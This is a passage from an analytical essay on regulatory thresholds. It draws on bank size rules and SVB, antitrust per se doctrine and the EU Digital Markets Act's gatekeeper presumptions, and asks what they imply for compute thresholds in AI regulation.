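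The review treats the threshold as a contributing cause. After the 2018 law, the Fed lowered its requirements for banks of this size and supervised them less assertively. Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023) quotes the review's conclusion that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient. American Action Forum's *A mea culpa from the Fed* disputes even this, and points instead to inflation and the Fed's own interest-rate rises.

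The Fed's critics have a point, because a stress test would not necessarily have caught Silicon Valley Bank's problem. The Fed's main scenario for 2022 assumed falling interest rates, and the bank was in danger because rates rose. Keeping the threshold at $50 billion would have put the bank under closer examination, but examiners would still have had to look for the right weakness and act on it.

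### Banks that stay just under the line

A size threshold can also change how banks grow. Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds grew their assets and loans more slowly. Some banks near the $10 billion threshold, where the lighter set of rules began, slowed their deposit growth and later crossed the threshold quickly by buying other banks.

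Alvero, Ando and Xiao (2021), in *Watch what they do, not what they say*, used this behaviour to estimate what the rules cost. Suppose a bank would earn the most with $52 billion in assets, and staying at $49.9 billion would reduce its profit by $3 million a year. If it stays at $49.9 billion anyway, the rules that apply above $50 billion must cost it more than $3 million a year. Researchers can therefore estimate the cost from how many banks crowd just below a threshold and how many are missing just above it, without asking the banks, which have a reason to exaggerate.

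The estimated cost for a bank with $50 billion in assets was 0.52% of annual profit, or $4.16 million a year, enough to pay for about 52 extra compliance officers. The wider effects were small. Bank lending fell by 0.065%, and the output of companies that depend on bank loans fell by 0.02%. Most surveys of banks had produced much higher cost estimates.

ICLE, a law and economics research centre, objects that thresholds have encouraged companies to cluster just below them and have sped up mergers. This could be true even if the average cost is low, because a bank already near the threshold can avoid the rules by growing a little less. The clustering is a reason to phase duties in gradually, so that a company gains less by staying just below a threshold.

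### Price-fixing and the rule of reason

The per se rule in US competition law covers types of conduct instead of amounts. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Almost every contract restrains somebody, so courts normally ask whether an agreement is unreasonable. Under this "rule of reason", the plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition, for example by raising prices across a market. The defendant can then offer a justification, such as better service, and the plaintiff can reply that a less harmful agreement would have achieved the same thing.

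Price-fixing between competitors is illegal in itself. If two bakeries with 3% of a city's bread sales agree on the price of a loaf, they break the law by making the agreement, even if the price is fair and nobody has to buy from them.

The Supreme Court gave its best-known explanation of antitrust's per se rule in *Northern Pacific Railway Co. v. United States* (1958). The railway had sold and leased millions of acres of land on the condition that the occupants ship their goods on its trains if its rates matched those of its competitors. Justice Hugo Black wrote that some practices have such a "pernicious effect on competition" and so little benefit that courts should condemn them without examining the harm they caused or the business reasons for them. He argued that this helps businesses know what is illegal and spares courts long, complicated economic investigations that often settle nothing.

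The argument accepts that a few harmless agreements will be illegal too, so it works only if those are rare. Black's examples of automatically illegal agreements were price-fixing, dividing up markets, group boycotts and tying one product to another, as the railway had done. Courts later narrowed the rules on boycotts and tying because they came to see that some of these arrangements were harmless or useful.

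In *Leegin Creative Leather Products v. PSKS* (2007), the Court also removed minimum resale prices from the per se class. Leegin made Brighton handbags and belts, and refused to supply shops that sold them below its suggested prices. Kay's Kloset, a Texas shop, discounted the brand by 20%, and Leegin cut it off. Minimum resale prices had been illegal per se since 1911, so the trial judge excluded Leegin's expert evidence about the benefits of its policy. The shop's owner, PSKS, won a judgment of almost $4 million.

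The Supreme Court overruled the 1911 case by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that a per se rule is appropriate only when courts have considerable experience with a practice and can predict that they would nearly always condemn it. He found that minimum prices did not meet this test. If a shop trains its staff and displays a product well, customers can get advice there and then buy from a discounter that offers neither. A minimum price lets the first shop recover the cost of its service, which can help the brand compete with other brands. It can also help shops or manufacturers run a hidden cartel, so the Court told judges to examine the effects case by case.

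Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, doubted that courts could easily tell the good cases from the bad ones. He also thought that nothing important had changed since Congress and the courts had last considered the question. The later litigation supports his first concern. PSKS, which had won a multimillion-dollar judgment under the per se rule, sued again over the same conduct under the rule of reason. The courts dismissed the case because PSKS had not identified a plausible market that Leegin's policy harmed.

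Plaintiffs in rule-of-reason cases usually lose at the first step. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Supreme Court cited a count of such cases since 1977 in which 809 of 897 ended there because the plaintiff had not shown enough harm to competition. Many of these claims may have been weak, but proving harm in a complicated market takes money and expert witnesses, so the choice of test often decides who wins.

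### The Digital Markets Act

EU lawmakers similarly complained that their own competition law acts after the harm and requires a long investigation of complex facts in each case. The Digital Markets Act of 2022 instead puts duties on large online platforms in advance, once the European Commission designates them as "gatekeepers" that other businesses depend on to reach customers.

The legal test is qualitative. A gatekeeper must have a significant impact on the EU market, provide an important gateway between businesses and users, and have a lasting position. The Act presumes all this from a set of figures:

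- turnover in the EU of at least €7.5 billion in each of three years, or a market value of at least €75 billion, with the same service in at least three member states
- at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU
- those user numbers in each of the last three years

A company that meets the thresholds can still argue that, exceptionally, it is not a gatekeeper. The Commission may reject arguments that do not "manifestly" call the presumption into question. Otherwise it can open a market investigation, which takes several months.

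In 2023, ByteDance argued that it should not be designated a gatekeeper under the EU's Digital Markets Act, although TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU in 2022, almost three times the threshold. It said that most of its market value came from outside the EU and that TikTok's users also used competing networks. The Commission rejected these arguments without an investigation. The EU's General Court (2024) upheld the decision, observing that TikTok had grown very fast and that young users spent more time on it than on other social networks.

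Microsoft's Edge browser also met the numerical thresholds, but the Commission decided in February 2024 not to designate it, and a competitor, Opera, challenged that decision. According to the General Court's *Digital Markets Act* (2026), a press release on its September ruling, the Commission was entitled to rely on how little people used Edge compared with other browsers. Edge also runs on Blink, a browser engine that Microsoft does not fully control, and coming pre-installed on Windows had not made it an important gateway. PPC Land's *Opera loses Edge gatekeeper case* (2026) explains that if Edge had been designated, Windows users across the EU would have been offered a choice of browsers.

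Apple's iMessage, Microsoft's Bing and Microsoft's advertising service also avoided designation. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a big basket, everyone looks small* points out that every service that went through a market investigation did so. The investigations may have been thorough enough to correct the thresholds' mistakes, or the Commission may open them only when it is already half convinced that a service should not be designated. Either way, a company's chances of avoiding designation depend mostly on its first set of arguments.

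The General Court requires those arguments to have a "high degree of plausibility", and an adviser to the EU's highest court endorsed that standard in October 2026 when he recommended dismissing ByteDance's appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, notes that the adviser would make companies submit all their evidence with the first notification. In an ordinary competition case, the Commission must prove its case, and companies can bring new evidence to court. The adviser would also require the Commission to investigate whenever the arguments meet the standard. The highest court has not yet ruled, but its judges follow such advice in about four cases out of five, according to The Straits Times' *Setback for TikTok as EU court adviser backs gatekeeper label*.

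In June 2026, the General Court annulled the Commission's designation of Meta for its Marketplace service but upheld the one for Messenger.

### Where the comparisons with AI break down

A driver who exceeds the alcohol limit commits an offence, while a developer that trains a model with 10^26 operations only takes on duties. Being wrongly caught by the threshold therefore harms the developer much less, so a compute threshold can rely on a weaker proxy. But road-safety researchers had 33 years of fatal crashes to study and still disagree about the effect of alcohol limits. AI catastrophes are too rare for anyone to measure a 10% reduction in them, so lawmakers will have to judge their thresholds by indirect evidence such as test results and incidents. The same amount of compute also produces more capable models every year, whereas alcohol affects drivers much as it did in 1983.

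Silicon Valley Bank took two years to triple in size, which was already too fast for its supervisors, but an AI developer can cross a compute threshold in a single training run. A cluster of banks just under a size threshold reveals what the rules cost, but a cluster of models just under 10^26 operations would not, because developers save money by using less compute whatever the law requires.

Competition lawyers have learned from more than a century of cases which practices are nearly always harmful. By Kennedy's test, hardly any practice in frontier AI would qualify for a per se ban yet. That test is sensible where a mistake means overpriced handbags, since a court can order compensation, but much less suitable where the first case might be a mass-casualty attack. Judges themselves also revised the competition rules, but they cannot revise a compute threshold in a statute.

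The Digital Markets Act is the closest parallel. Both it and the EU's AI Act require "sufficiently substantiated" arguments that a case is exceptional, and the Commission's guidelines on the AI Act add the word "manifestly". Courts may therefore apply a similarly high standard to a developer that contests its classification. But the General Court based its standard partly on "manifestly", which the AI Act's own rebuttal provision does not contain. The gatekeeper rules also assume that a platform's position lasts years, and rely on three years of user figures. The Commission designated ByteDance in September 2023, and the case was still undecided in December 2026. A developer that contested a frontier model's classification for that long could win after it had withdrawn the model from sale.
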